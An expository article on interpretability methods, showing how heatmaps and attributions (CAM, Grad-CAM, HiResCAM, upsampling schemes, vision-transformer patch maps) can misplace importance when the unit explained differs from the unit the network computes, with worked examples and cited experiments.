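# When the unit of an explanation does not match the unit of computation

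## Units of explanation and units of computation

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks learn and why they produce their outputs. Many of its results are claims about parts, such as which pixels led a classifier to the label "dog", which word lowered a sentiment score, or which neuron responds to quotation marks. To make such a claim, a researcher must first choose what kind of part to examine. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even methods called "unsupervised" depend on such a choice. The network itself computes with the quantities its layers pass to one another, which may not match the parts the researcher chose. For example, a common image classifier bases its answer on a grid of 49 cells, while a heatmap explaining that answer colours 50,176 pixels.

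The arithmetic that converts importance values for 49 cells into values for 50,176 pixels can assign importance to pixels that contributed nothing. The same problem occurs with words, neurons and whole circuits. Understanding it requires a rough idea of what the two main families of network compute.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network takes in an image as a grid of pixels, and each layer computes new grids from the previous ones. In each layer, a small filter, often three cells by three, slides over the grid. At each position, the layer multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights and writes the sum of the products into a new grid. Each filter produces one such grid, called a *feature map*, which forms one channel of the layer's output. A layer has dozens or hundreds of channels, and each filter in the next layer covers the same small window in all of them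 at once. When a filter moves two cells at a time instead of one (a stride of 2), the new grid has half the height and half the width of the old one.

*Deep Residual Learning* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a widely used network design with 34 layers. The network turns an image of 224×224 pixels into successively smaller grids of 112×112, 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 cells. The grids lose spatial detail as they shrink, but each cell holds more numbers because the number of channels grows from 64 to 512. The network then averages each of the 512 channels over the final grid, and a last layer computes scores for 1,000 classes from those averages.

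Each cell of the 7×7 grid lines up with a block of 32×32 pixels, but it does not depend on that block alone. Its *receptive field*, the region of the input that can influence it, grows with every layer. For a simple chain of layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 ⋯ s_(l−1),

where k_l is the filter width in layer l and the s terms are the strides of the layers before it. A 3×3 filter with stride 2 followed by another 3×3 filter gives 1 + 2 + 2·2 = 7 pixels. For a 50-layer residual network the figure is 483, more than twice the width of the image, so every cell of the last grid can depend on every pixel. Most of that dependence is slight. Pixels near the centre of the field have more paths to the cell, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive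 Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence follows a bell curve occupying only a fraction of the theoretical field. The part with appreciable influence is the *effective receptive field*.

### Transformers

A transformer works on a sequence. The sequence consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words in a text, or square patches in an image. Each token enters at a *position*, a slot that persists through all the layers, and at each position the network keeps one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the *residual stream*. Layers do not overwrite it. Each one adds its output to what is already there. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one block of a transformer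 as

h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, and only attention carries information from one position to another. An attention layer contains several heads. For every position i, each head computes weights A_ij that add up to 1. The head then forms the weighted sum Σ_j A_ij v_j, where v_j is a vector computed from position j, and adds a transformed copy of that sum to the stream at i. If a head updates position 8 with weight 0.9 on position 3 and 0.1 on position 8 itself, it adds mostly information from position 3.

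After one attention layer, the vector at position 8 no longer describes only the eighth token, although people still label it with that token. Elhage and colleagues believe that the residual stream often has subspaces devoted to tokens other than the current one. Many transformers also have a *[CLS] token*, an extra token that doesn't represent any word or patch and whose final vector is used for classification. That vector gets all its information about the input through attention.

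### Neurons, features, circuits and patching

A *neuron* is one of the values in a layer. It is a weighted sum of earlier values, usually passed through a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several unrelated properties. A *feature* is a property that the network represents internally. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space, the space of all the values a layer can take. The direction may match a single neuron or involve thousands. To find such directions, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary.

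Papers use the terms "feature" and "unit" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings of "feature": single neurons, linear directions, dictionary entries and nodes of circuits. It attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts any scalar function of the network's input as a unit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) considers such a definition too broad for a feature, because a "car and cat detector" would then count just as much as a "car detector".

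The architecture gives some guidance about which parts of a model are meaningful. Inside an MLP, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons preferred axes. The residual stream has no preferred axes, because rotating it, together with all the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behavior. A single coordinate of the stream is therefore a poor candidate for a meaningful part.

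A *circuit* is a subgraph of the network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Its nodes may be attention heads, MLPs or features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. A graph of influence scores can look similar but contain less information. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) acknowledges that its own graphs show how strongly one node influenced another but omit the function that joins the nodes, so nobody could compute the model's output from them.

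*Attribution* gives each input or internal part a score for its contribution to a chosen output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the additive form, in which the scores φ_i for an input x must sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the actual output and the output for some reference input x′, such as a black image. In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on a clean and a corrupted input, replace an internal value in one run with its value from the other, and measure the change in the output. Most studies put corrupted values into the clean run ("noising"), and some do the reverse ("denoising").

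### The two units and the steps between them

The *unit of explanation* is the kind of thing an explanation assigns importance or a role to, such as a pixel, word, neuron, feature or circuit. The *unit of computation* is the quantity that the network's later steps use, such as a feature-map cell, a vector at one position or a direction in activation space. Olah compares a layer's activations to the memory of a compiled program, which a reverse engineer has to divide into variables before the instructions make sense. The first division may well be wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends treating the explanatory object as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron, for instance, can check whether the relevant computation remains in the wider population of neurons.

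Where the two units differ, a method has to convert between them by aggregation, projection, or both. *Aggregation* combines several computed quantities into one reported number, such as their sum, average, norm (the length of a vector) or maximum. *Projection* takes a quantity computed in one space and expresses it in another, for example by showing a feature-map cell as pixels. For subspaces, it means more narrowly keeping only the part of a vector that lies along chosen directions. A typical heatmap method uses both operations. It takes a weighted sum of the 512 channels at each cell, then enlarges the 7×7 result to 224×224. Opposing contributions can cancel in the sum, as when +3 and −3 add to 0. The enlargement produces about a thousand pixel values per cell that the network did not compute.

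*Spurious localization* occurs when an explanation assigns importance to a place or part that did not contribute as claimed. It is a failure of *faithfulness*, the agreement between an explanation and what the network does, as opposed to what looks sensible to people. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) measured a clear case in networks whose raw output goes through a final decoding step. If that step keeps only the direction of the output vector, an input that changes only the vector's length cannot change the prediction, but a heatmap for the raw coordinates still gives that input credit. On synthetic tasks whose construction determined which inputs were irrelevant, attribution methods applied to raw coordinates placed 24–72% of their total attribution on those inputs.

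Some explanations that seem spurious are only coarse. "The evidence is in the upper left quarter" is imprecise, but it is true if the evidence is there. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dermatologist who has to judge the border of a skin lesion and gets nothing useful from a map of the mole's general area. The map is too coarse for that purpose, but it contains no error. A reader makes an error by taking the edge of the coloured blob to be the edge of the evidence.

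More computation reduces noise but does not remove spurious localization. Many attribution methods average over random samples, and for a standard sampling estimator, Sarpong and Commey give a variance proportional to 1/M for M samples. But a method that enlarges the wrong grid will converge on the wrong location even with unlimited samples.

People may dislike a map that is faithful to the model. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a set of x-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A classifier trained on them will learn to use the cross. A map that marks the cross is correct, but a user would probably call it bad, while a spurious map that covered the tumour would look right. Because human approval can't show which map is faithful, the same researchers built a dataset with a known answer. They pasted geometric shapes of six classes onto backgrounds drawn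 from one common distribution. The background therefore carries no information about the class, yet the models still reached about 99% accuracy. Any importance a map assigns to the background counts as a mistake.

### A product of two inputs

A mismatch of units can occur even in a product of two inputs, without an enlarged grid or a deep network. Consider y = x1·x2 at x1 = x2 = 1, where removing an input means setting it to 0. The output is 1. Removing either input alone lowers it by 1, so the single effects sum to 2, but removing both also lowers it by 1. The output depends on the pair, and assigning a share of it to x1 requires an additional rule. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) makes the same point with 3·x1·x2, where measuring the influence of x1 requires either fixing x2 or averaging over it.

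Several rules can score the inputs. Removing either input from (1, 1) gives it a score of 1, while restoring either input from (0, 0) gives it a score of 0. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output when added. Here each input contributes 0 when added first and 1 when added second, so each gets 1/2. Integrated gradients, a method that accumulates the slope of the function along a straight line from a reference to the actual input, also gives (1/2, 1/2) with the reference (0, 0). Sarpong and Commey show that with the reference (1, 0) it gives (0, 1), because only x2 changes along the line. They regard both answers as valid, each for its own comparison.

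Shapley's axioms single out one split once someone has decided what an absent input looks like and accepted that interchangeable inputs should get equal scores. Those are sensible conventions, but nothing in the function corresponds to the 1/2 assigned to x1. A reader who takes it to mean that removing x1 would halve the output is mistaken, since removing x1 takes the output to 0.

The same arithmetic applies to experiments on a network's internal parts. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the joint effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. For the product, the single effects are 1 and 1 and the interaction is −1, so the joint effect is 1. The interaction can also be positive, when parts can substitute for one another. With y = max(x1, x2)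 at (1, 1), removing either input alone leaves y unchanged, while removing both lowers y by 1.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports such a case in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Eleven attention heads do this work, some of them as backups for the others. Disabling each head on its own reduced the model's margin on the task by amounts that summed to 0.67, while disabling all eleven together reduced it by 1.30, from 2.57 in the intact model. For a random set of eleven heads, the single effects did roughly add up to the joint effect, so scores for single heads are not always misleading.

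In larger networks the mismatch is harder to see than in a product of two numbers. Its main forms are these:

| Explanation | Unit reported | Unit computed | Step that joins them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap from a late convolutional layer | Pixel | Cell of a coarse feature map | Weighted sum over channels, then enlargement to image size |
| Patch map from an image transformer | Image patch | Vector at the patch's position, which may describe other parts of the image | Projection of the position's score onto the patch |
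| Token score | Word or token | Vector at a position, holding a mixture of tokens | Sum or norm over the vector, then a label from the original token |
| Attention rollout | Input token | Vectors that many heads move and transform | Average over heads, then multiplication of attention weights across layers |
| Label for a neuron or latent | Single neuron or dictionary entry | Direction spread over many neurons | Projection onto one axis or one dictionary entry |
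| Circuit diagram | Head, MLP or connection | Operation at particular positions on particular examples | Average over positions and examples |
| Patching result | One layer or one subspace | Several layers acting together, or the whole vector | Joint patching of a window of layers, or projection onto chosen directions |

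## Pixel heatmaps made from coarse convolutional layers

A large family of image heatmaps descends from class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced. CAM applies to classifiers that end as residual networks do, with channel averages followed by one linear layer. Write A^k_ij for the value of channel k at cell (i, j), Z for the number of cells, and w_k^c for the weight that connects channel k to class c. Apart from a constant, the score for class c is

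y^c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij.

Changing the order of the sums gives

y^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij M^c_ij, where M^c_ij = Σ_k w_k^c A^k_ij.

The grid M^c is the class activation map. Its values average to the class score, so each value divided by Z is the contribution of one cell. This contribution is exact because every operation after the last grid is linear. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) shows that the network can be rebuilt to apply the class weights at every cell before averaging. The predictions stay the same and the map becomes a layer of the network, so at the level of cells, CAM's unit of explanation is also a unit of computation.

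To turn the grid into a picture, the software usually sets negative values to zero and divides the rest by the largest one, so a map whose largest value is 0.02 looks as strong as one whose largest value is 20. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

CAM does not work for networks such as VGG, an older design in which several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them follow the last grid. These networks have no single weight w_k^c. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced it with an average gradient:

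α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

L^c_ij = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k_ij).

The gradient ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij is the rate at which the score changes with the value at one cell. The ReLU keeps only the cells that count in favour of the class. For VGG, the result is a 14×14 grid. Grad-CAM requires only a derivative from the network, so Selvaraju and colleagues could also apply it to systems that write captions or answer questions about images.

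In a network that averages each channel before its linear layer, the gradient equals w_k^c/Z in every cell, so averaging it loses nothing and Grad-CAM gives the same picture as CAM. In other networks the gradient differs from cell to cell, and Grad-CAM discards those differences. This averaging error puts importance in the wrong cells. The enlargement error arises later, when either CAM or Grad-CAM transfers a cell's importance to pixels.

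### One weight for a whole channel

A single channel with four cells is enough to show the averaging error. Suppose that the channel's values and the gradient of the output y are

A = [[1, 0], [4, 0]] and ∂y/∂A = [[1, 1], [0, 0]].

If y is the sum of the two upper cells of the feature map [[1, 0], [4, 0]], it equals 1, and the lower cells have no effect on it. The mean gradient over the four cells is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives [[0.5, 0], [2, 0]]. The lower left cell gets 80% of the total importance because its activation is large and Grad-CAM multiplies it by the mean gradient instead of the cell's own gradient, which is 0.

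Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed multiplying cell by cell instead:

H^c_ij = Σ_k (∂y^c/∂A^k_ij) · A^k_ij.

In the example this gives [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which sums to the output. Draelos and Carin describe a limitation of Grad-CAM: each channel can contribute to the map only its own pattern of activity or the exact negative of that pattern, whereas the later layers may amplify one cell of a channel and reverse the sign of another.

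HiResCAM is exact when the grid comes from the last convolutional layer and a single fully connected layer follows. The score is then a weighted sum of all cell values plus a constant. Each gradient is one of the weights, so each product in the formula is a term that the network adds. If several fully connected layers follow, the guarantee no longer holds. The product y = x1·x2 from the previous section shows why. At x1 = x2 = 1, gradient times value attributes 1 to each input, for a total of 2, but the output is 1. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method with a guarantee for every convolutional architecture.

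To measure how far Grad-CAM's map is from the exact map, they modified two networks, a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, so that each ended in one fully connected layer without averaging. On photographs of 20 kinds of object, the mean distance between the two maps ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. HiResCAM's distance was 0 by definition, because the exact map is the HiResCAM map. Crowd workers also compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had made each map. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 53% of the answers called Grad-CAM better focused and 26% chose HiResCAM. The less accurate map tended to look better, which could mislead a doctor. In examples from chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two abnormalities of the lung, while HiResCAM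 highlighted the lungs.

*CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) supports averaging by pointing out that gradients at single cells are very sensitive. A small change in activity can produce a misleadingly large change in weight, and averaging suppresses this noise. This argument applies only to networks with non-linear layers after the grid. If a single linear layer follows, the gradient is a fixed weight that does not vary with the image, so there is no such noise to remove.

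The averaging error is also absent from many widely used networks. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all average each channel over its cells, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same maps for them. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) compared heatmap methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the two methods got practically identical scores. The error matters for VGG and for networks that keep every cell separate until the final layers. Face recognition systems often do this, and Zhang and Günther found Grad-CAM's maps for these systems spatially inconsistent.

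### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested these methods on networks with a known blind area. They began with a theorem about an untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block of cells) and one linear layer. The weights for the lower half of the pooled grid are zero, so that half cannot affect the score. All the other weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at cell (i, j) satisfies

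E[GC_ij] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖.

Here h×w is the size of the grid before pooling, h′×w′ is its size after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the norm of the image patch under the filter at that cell. The bound does not depend on whether the cell is in the upper or lower half. Grad-CAM therefore gives a positive expected value to every cell whose patch is not entirely black, including cells that cannot affect the score.

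The expected value is positive only because the ReLU removes negative values. The random channel weights are symmetric around zero, so before the ReLU the weighted sum at a cell is as likely to be negative as positive. The more important result is that Grad-CAM treats connected and disconnected cells alike. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes only an untrained network and allows only one linear layer after the convolution. Some theoretical work suggests that certain networks stay close to their initial state during training, but the researchers did not rely on this and trained a realistic network as well.

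That network was a VGG16 without its last pooling step, which left a final grid of 14×14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, Taimeskhanov and colleagues fixed all weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero. They traced the effect back through the convolutions and showed that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not influence the output. After training on ImageNet, the masked network had the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of the validation images, against 90.4% for the same network without the mask. Its top guess was correct for 66.5% of the images, against 71.5% without the mask. The loss was small, probably because the main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually near the centre.

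The researchers needed test images with something recognisable in the blind area. For the STACK-MIX dataset, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class, for each of 100 animal classes. The visible seam made these images unrealistic, so they made a second dataset, STACK-GEN, by using an image generator to produce 100 pictures of one animal stacked on another of the same kind. They cropped these pictures so that one animal lay mostly in the blind area. They then measured the ratio of the heatmap's norm within the blind rows to the norm of the whole heatmap, which should be zero.

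| Method | How it weights a channel | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGradCAM | Average gradient, with more weight on active cells | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| GradCAM++ | Average of positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| ScoreCAM | Score after masking the image with the channel | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| AblationCAM | Fall in the score after setting the channel to zero | 21.0% | 20.8% |
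| Opti-CAM | Search for the weights that give the masked image the highest score | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | Main direction of variation in the channels, whatever the class | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0% | 0% |

Because the measure is a norm rather than a share of total importance, a uniform map would score 49%, the square root of 54/224. Grad-CAM is well below that level, though its scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points on STACK-MIX. EigenCAM is slightly above it, so on these images it was no better at avoiding the blind area than a uniform map.

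ScoreCAM and AblationCAM do not use gradients but still placed importance in the blind area, so noisy or badly averaged gradients cannot be the whole explanation. The seven failing methods all multiply an entire channel by one number, so a channel that matters because of an animal's head at the top of the image also adds importance wherever the same pattern occurs at the bottom.

HiResCAM gets a perfect result because the masked weights are zero, which makes the gradient zero in every disconnected cell. Draelos and Carin's guarantee does not cover this network because it has three fully connected layers. The experiment gives no evidence that HiResCAM ranks the connected cells correctly.

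### Receptive fields and drawn squares

HiResCAM had the opposite problem in the same experiment. Its enlarged map was blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the score. HiResCAM could therefore never assign any importance to rows 89 to 170, all of which could affect the score.

The geometry explains these numbers. Only the top five rows of cells were still connected to the output. A heatmap draws each cell as a square of 16×16 pixels, so the fifth row of cells covers pixel rows 65 to 80, and interpolation stretches its colour to row 88. But by the formula in the previous section, a cell in VGG16's last convolutional layer has a receptive field 196 pixels wide. The fifth row's receptive fields are centred on pixel row 72 and reach down to row 170, the last row above the blind area.

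Pixels at the edge of a receptive field have little influence, so the size of the blank region alone overstates the mistake. In *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020) measured the effective receptive field of VGG-16 by averaging the gradient of the last feature map with respect to the pixels over various images and fitting a bell curve to the result. The curve fitted well (R² = 0.99), with standard deviations of 31.8 pixels horizontally and 33.4 vertically. With this spread, only about 4% of a cell's sensitivity falls within its own 16×16 square. If the masked network has a similar spread, roughly 30% of the sensitivity of a cell in the fifth row lies below pixel row 88, where HiResCAM's map is blank, which is far too much to dismiss as an edge effect.

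HiResCAM's guarantee therefore applies to cells. Draelos and Carin consider enlarging the map to image size acceptable because convolutional networks usually preserve spatial relationships. This is expected because when an object moves across the image by one stride, the pattern in the grid moves by one cell, except near the border, so each step of one cell moves the centre of the receptive field by one stride. Mucsányi and colleagues call the enlargement "not theoretically justified" but add that the maps do fairly well in tests. In the worst case a map can miss the responsible pixel altogether, though they regard the known examples as artificial.

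However, a classifier learns only from a label for the whole image, so nothing in its training requires a cell to describe the pixels beneath it. If the network averages each channel over the grid, swapping the contents of two cells leaves every class score unchanged. Mucsányi and colleagues contrast this with segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. These networks train on a correct label for each place, which pushes each cell to describe its own area.

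Zhang and Günther's method, FAME, looks for the pixels that influence individual cells of a 7×7 grid. It changes an image in many small steps to push all the values at one cell towards zero, then marks the pixels that changed most. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a 101-layer ResNet depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. On a face in profile, the pixels marked for each cell of a shallow recognition network matched the area beneath it fairly well. In deeper networks the marked areas grew and shifted, so that cells in the top row took their information from the centre of the face.

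A shift is more serious than a spread because it puts the coloured blob in the wrong place rather than just making it too small. The evidence for shifts is thin, consisting of example images made with a procedure that was first used to attack networks. The procedure finds the pixels through which a cell is easiest to suppress, and these may differ from the pixels that produced the cell's value. Even so, the examples contradict the assumption that a cell depends only on the pixels beneath it.

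### Interpolation and Gaussian upsampling

Most heatmap software enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cells. The interpolation determines the outline people see. If one cell of a 7×7 grid has the value 1 and all its neighbours have the value 0, the region above half the maximum is a rounded diamond 32 pixels across, whatever the shape of the evidence in the image. Kim and colleagues noticed such diamonds and crosses in Grad-CAM maps and traced them to the interpolation.

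Their alternative, Gaussian upsampling, spreads the value of each cell over the pixels in proportion to their measured influence on it:

L_xy = Σ_ij L_ij · exp(−(x − s·i)²/(2σ_X²) − (y − s·j)²/(2σ_Y²)),

where s is the width of a cell in pixels, 16 for VGG-16, and the σ terms are the standard deviations of the effective receptive field. A pixel then receives something from distant cells too, as it should if it influenced them. The resulting map is blurrier than a bilinear one. The blur is not a defect, since the network's own convolutions mixed the pixels and the coarse grid contains no record of which pixel contributed what.

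Kim and colleagues independently derived the same formula for cell-by-cell weights as HiResCAM. They combined both kinds of enlargement with these weights and with Grad-CAM's averaged weights. For each map, they kept the half of the pixels with the highest values, masked the rest and measured how much VGG-16's confidence fell, where a smaller drop suggests a better map.

| Weights | Bilinear enlargement | Gaussian upsampling |
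|---|---|---|
| One average per channel (Grad-CAM) | 47.9% | 43.6% |
| Separate for each cell | 79.2% | 39.9% |

Cell-by-cell weights did best with Gaussian upsampling and by far the worst with bilinear enlargement. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to smoothness, since Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient spreads importance to other active cells and so acts as a blur. They got maps much like Grad-CAM's by blurring the cell-by-cell map with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. On this account, Grad-CAM's averaging error partly compensates for drawing each cell's square too small, so fixing only the averaging can make the heatmap worse.

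Part of the difference may come from the masking test itself. Zhang and Günther remark that object classifiers need fairly large connected regions, so the test gives a lower score to any map whose highest-rated pixels are scattered, even if those pixels are the right ones. The table also compares smoothing only with no smoothing, so it does not show that the measured receptive field is the best width. A single bell curve averaged over many images cannot correct for receptive fields that shift from cell to cell.

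### Whether a sharper map contains more evidence

Researchers have tried to sharpen Grad-CAM maps since the first Grad-CAM paper. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation, a method that produces fine drawings of edges and textures. The combination showed a cat's stripes where Grad-CAM alone showed a blob. Draelos and Carin note that when Adebayo and colleagues later replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, the combined method still produced convincing pictures, while plain Grad-CAM maps changed as they should. The fine lines had come largely from the image rather than from what the network had learned.

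Later methods get finer detail from different sources. *F-CAM* (2021) attaches a trainable decoder to the classifier and fine-tunes it on foreground and background pixels sampled from the original coarse map. If those pixels are chosen wrongly, the decoder is trained on the errors. *Poly-CAM* (2022) combines the enlarged late map with activations from earlier layers, whose grids are finer. Those activations are part of the network's computation, but early layers respond to much the same edges whatever the class, so the information about the class still comes from the late, coarse layers.

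*FeatUp* (2024) sharpens the feature map before anyone computes a heatmap from it. The method shifts, crops, scales and flips the image slightly and runs the network on each version. It then looks for a fine feature map that reproduces all the coarse ones after the same changes and a learned blur. One variant fits a small separate network to each image. The faster variant learns a filter from many images and applies it to new ones in a single pass:

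F_fine[p] = (1/N) Σ_q F_coarse[q] · k_range(G[p], G[q]) · k_spatial(p, q).

G is the original image, N makes the weights sum to 1, and one k term is larger for pixels that look alike, while the other is larger for pixels that are close together. On a vision transformer, both variants did somewhat better than bilinear enlargement in a masking test.

The two variants differ in how strong their fine detail is as evidence about the network. Running the network on shifted copies of the image provides new measurements. If a small shift moves an object's edge from one cell into the next and the features change accordingly, that change provides information that a single 7×7 grid could not. The inference still assumes that the features move along with the image. The fast filter does not run the network again, so its output depends only on the coarse features, the image and what the filter learned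 in training. With the same trained filter, two networks with identical coarse features for an image would get identical fine maps, even if one had used a dog's ear and the other its nose. The filter would also tend to spread the importance of an ear over nearby fur of the same colour, because those pixels look alike. The edges in its maps follow edges in the photograph and need not mark where the network's evidence ends.

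CAMERAS, the method of Jalwana and colleagues, does not use image guidance. It enlarges the input in several steps to about 1,000×1,000 pixels and runs the network at each size. It averages the last convolutional layer's activations and gradients across sizes, then multiplies the two averages cell by cell. A larger input produces a grid with more cells, so the extra detail comes from the network, but from its response to a different input. Each receptive field now covers a smaller part of the object, and *FeatUp* warns that large inputs often make a network perform worse. CAMERAS limits this problem, without removing it, by using only the sizes at which the predicted class stays the same. Reducing the stride of the last layers also makes the grid finer, but it does not help much because the receptive fields stay large and the features stay blurry.

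Zhang and Günther avoid the enlargement by applying FAME to the class score and working directly on pixels. In a test that removed the highest-ranked 10% of pixels, their maps scored 0.43 and Grad-CAM's 0.27, where a higher score means more damage to the prediction. When the test removed 50%, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 2.26 against 2.17. FAME seems better at finding the few most important pixels than at ranking the rest. It is slow, taking up to 500 gradient steps per image, and it too blurs its result to make it readable.

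In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers that introduce or analyse class activation mapping methods. Newer methods combine several layers, explain why a network preferred one class to a similar one, or work with transformers. Grad-CAM remains the quickest tool for a first look. No rule for weighting channels yet guarantees faithfulness while also producing high-resolution maps, needing little computation and working on any model. Eshghi and colleagues conclude that a sharper map is not necessarily a better explanation, because it may show the wrong evidence in more detail.

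Eshghi and colleagues also describe newer methods that use the Segment Anything Model, a large network trained to outline objects, to add detail to another network's maps. The outlines then partly reflect what the outlining model has learned about objects, so a classifier that relied on one corner of an object may get a map that covers the whole object. Eshghi and colleagues want researchers to state which layer a map came from, how they normalised it and whether any outside model helped shape it.

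## Image patches whose vectors describe other parts of the image

The tokens of a vision transformer (ViT) are image patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. Heatmaps for these models usually colour each patch by a score computed at its position. This would be reasonable in an early layer of a convolutional network, where each cell depends only on nearby pixels. In a ViT, an attention head in the first layer can carry information between any two patches, so every patch vector can depend on the whole image from then on. Later layers can add enough to a vector to outweigh the patch's own content, and training often does nothing to prevent this. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, point out that most pre-training methods apply their loss only to the [CLS] token, so the patch vectors can hold whatever information is useful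 to [CLS].

Suppose an image has a dog at position 2 and plain sky at position 5. An early head copies information about the dog to position 5, whose vector becomes s + d, where s comes from the sky and d from the dog. A later head reads d from position 5 and adds it to [CLS]. Deleting the vector at position 5 now changes the prediction, but repainting the sky's pixels does not. Deleting the vector shows where the network stores the information, and repainting pixels shows which pixels it came from. It is a mistake to colour the sky on the heatmap because position 5 matters and then conclude that the prediction relied on something in the sky.

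Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found a similar pattern in ViT-B/16, a base-sized model with 16-pixel patches. They measured the cosine similarity between each patch's final vector and the [CLS] vector. The most similar patch was inside the box around the labelled object in only 42.7% of images. The figure was 68.4% for a residual network, for which they used the average over the grid instead of [CLS]. The high-scoring patches were mostly background. Masking the highest-scoring patches in the input image did not reduce accuracy, even when 70% of the patches were masked, and raised it by up to 1.2 points. Masking the lowest-scoring 70% instead cut accuracy by up to 60 points.

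Shi and colleagues conclude that information about the object spreads into background positions, which the network then uses as a shortcut. The masking experiment supports the claim about spreading, since the background's pixels were not needed. It is weaker evidence for the shortcut, because cosine similarity would also be high if [CLS] and the background positions had each received the same information from the object, with none passing from the background to [CLS]. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model raised the share of top patches inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, so long-range attention contributes to the effect. The restriction also lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

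### High-norm tokens and registers

The best-known case of patches whose vectors describe other parts of the image comes from DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that Meta trained on images without labels. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed bright specks in DINOv2's attention maps, mostly on empty background. The vectors at these positions had about ten times the usual norm. In the largest model, most norms were below 100, but 2.37% of the patch vectors exceeded 150. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of the six model sizes had them. They formed on patches that looked much like their neighbours.

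To learn what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained probes, simple linear models that try to predict some property from a single vector.

| Property to predict | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Pixels of the patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct |
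| Model of aircraft | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |
| Model of car | 10.8% correct | 85.2% correct |

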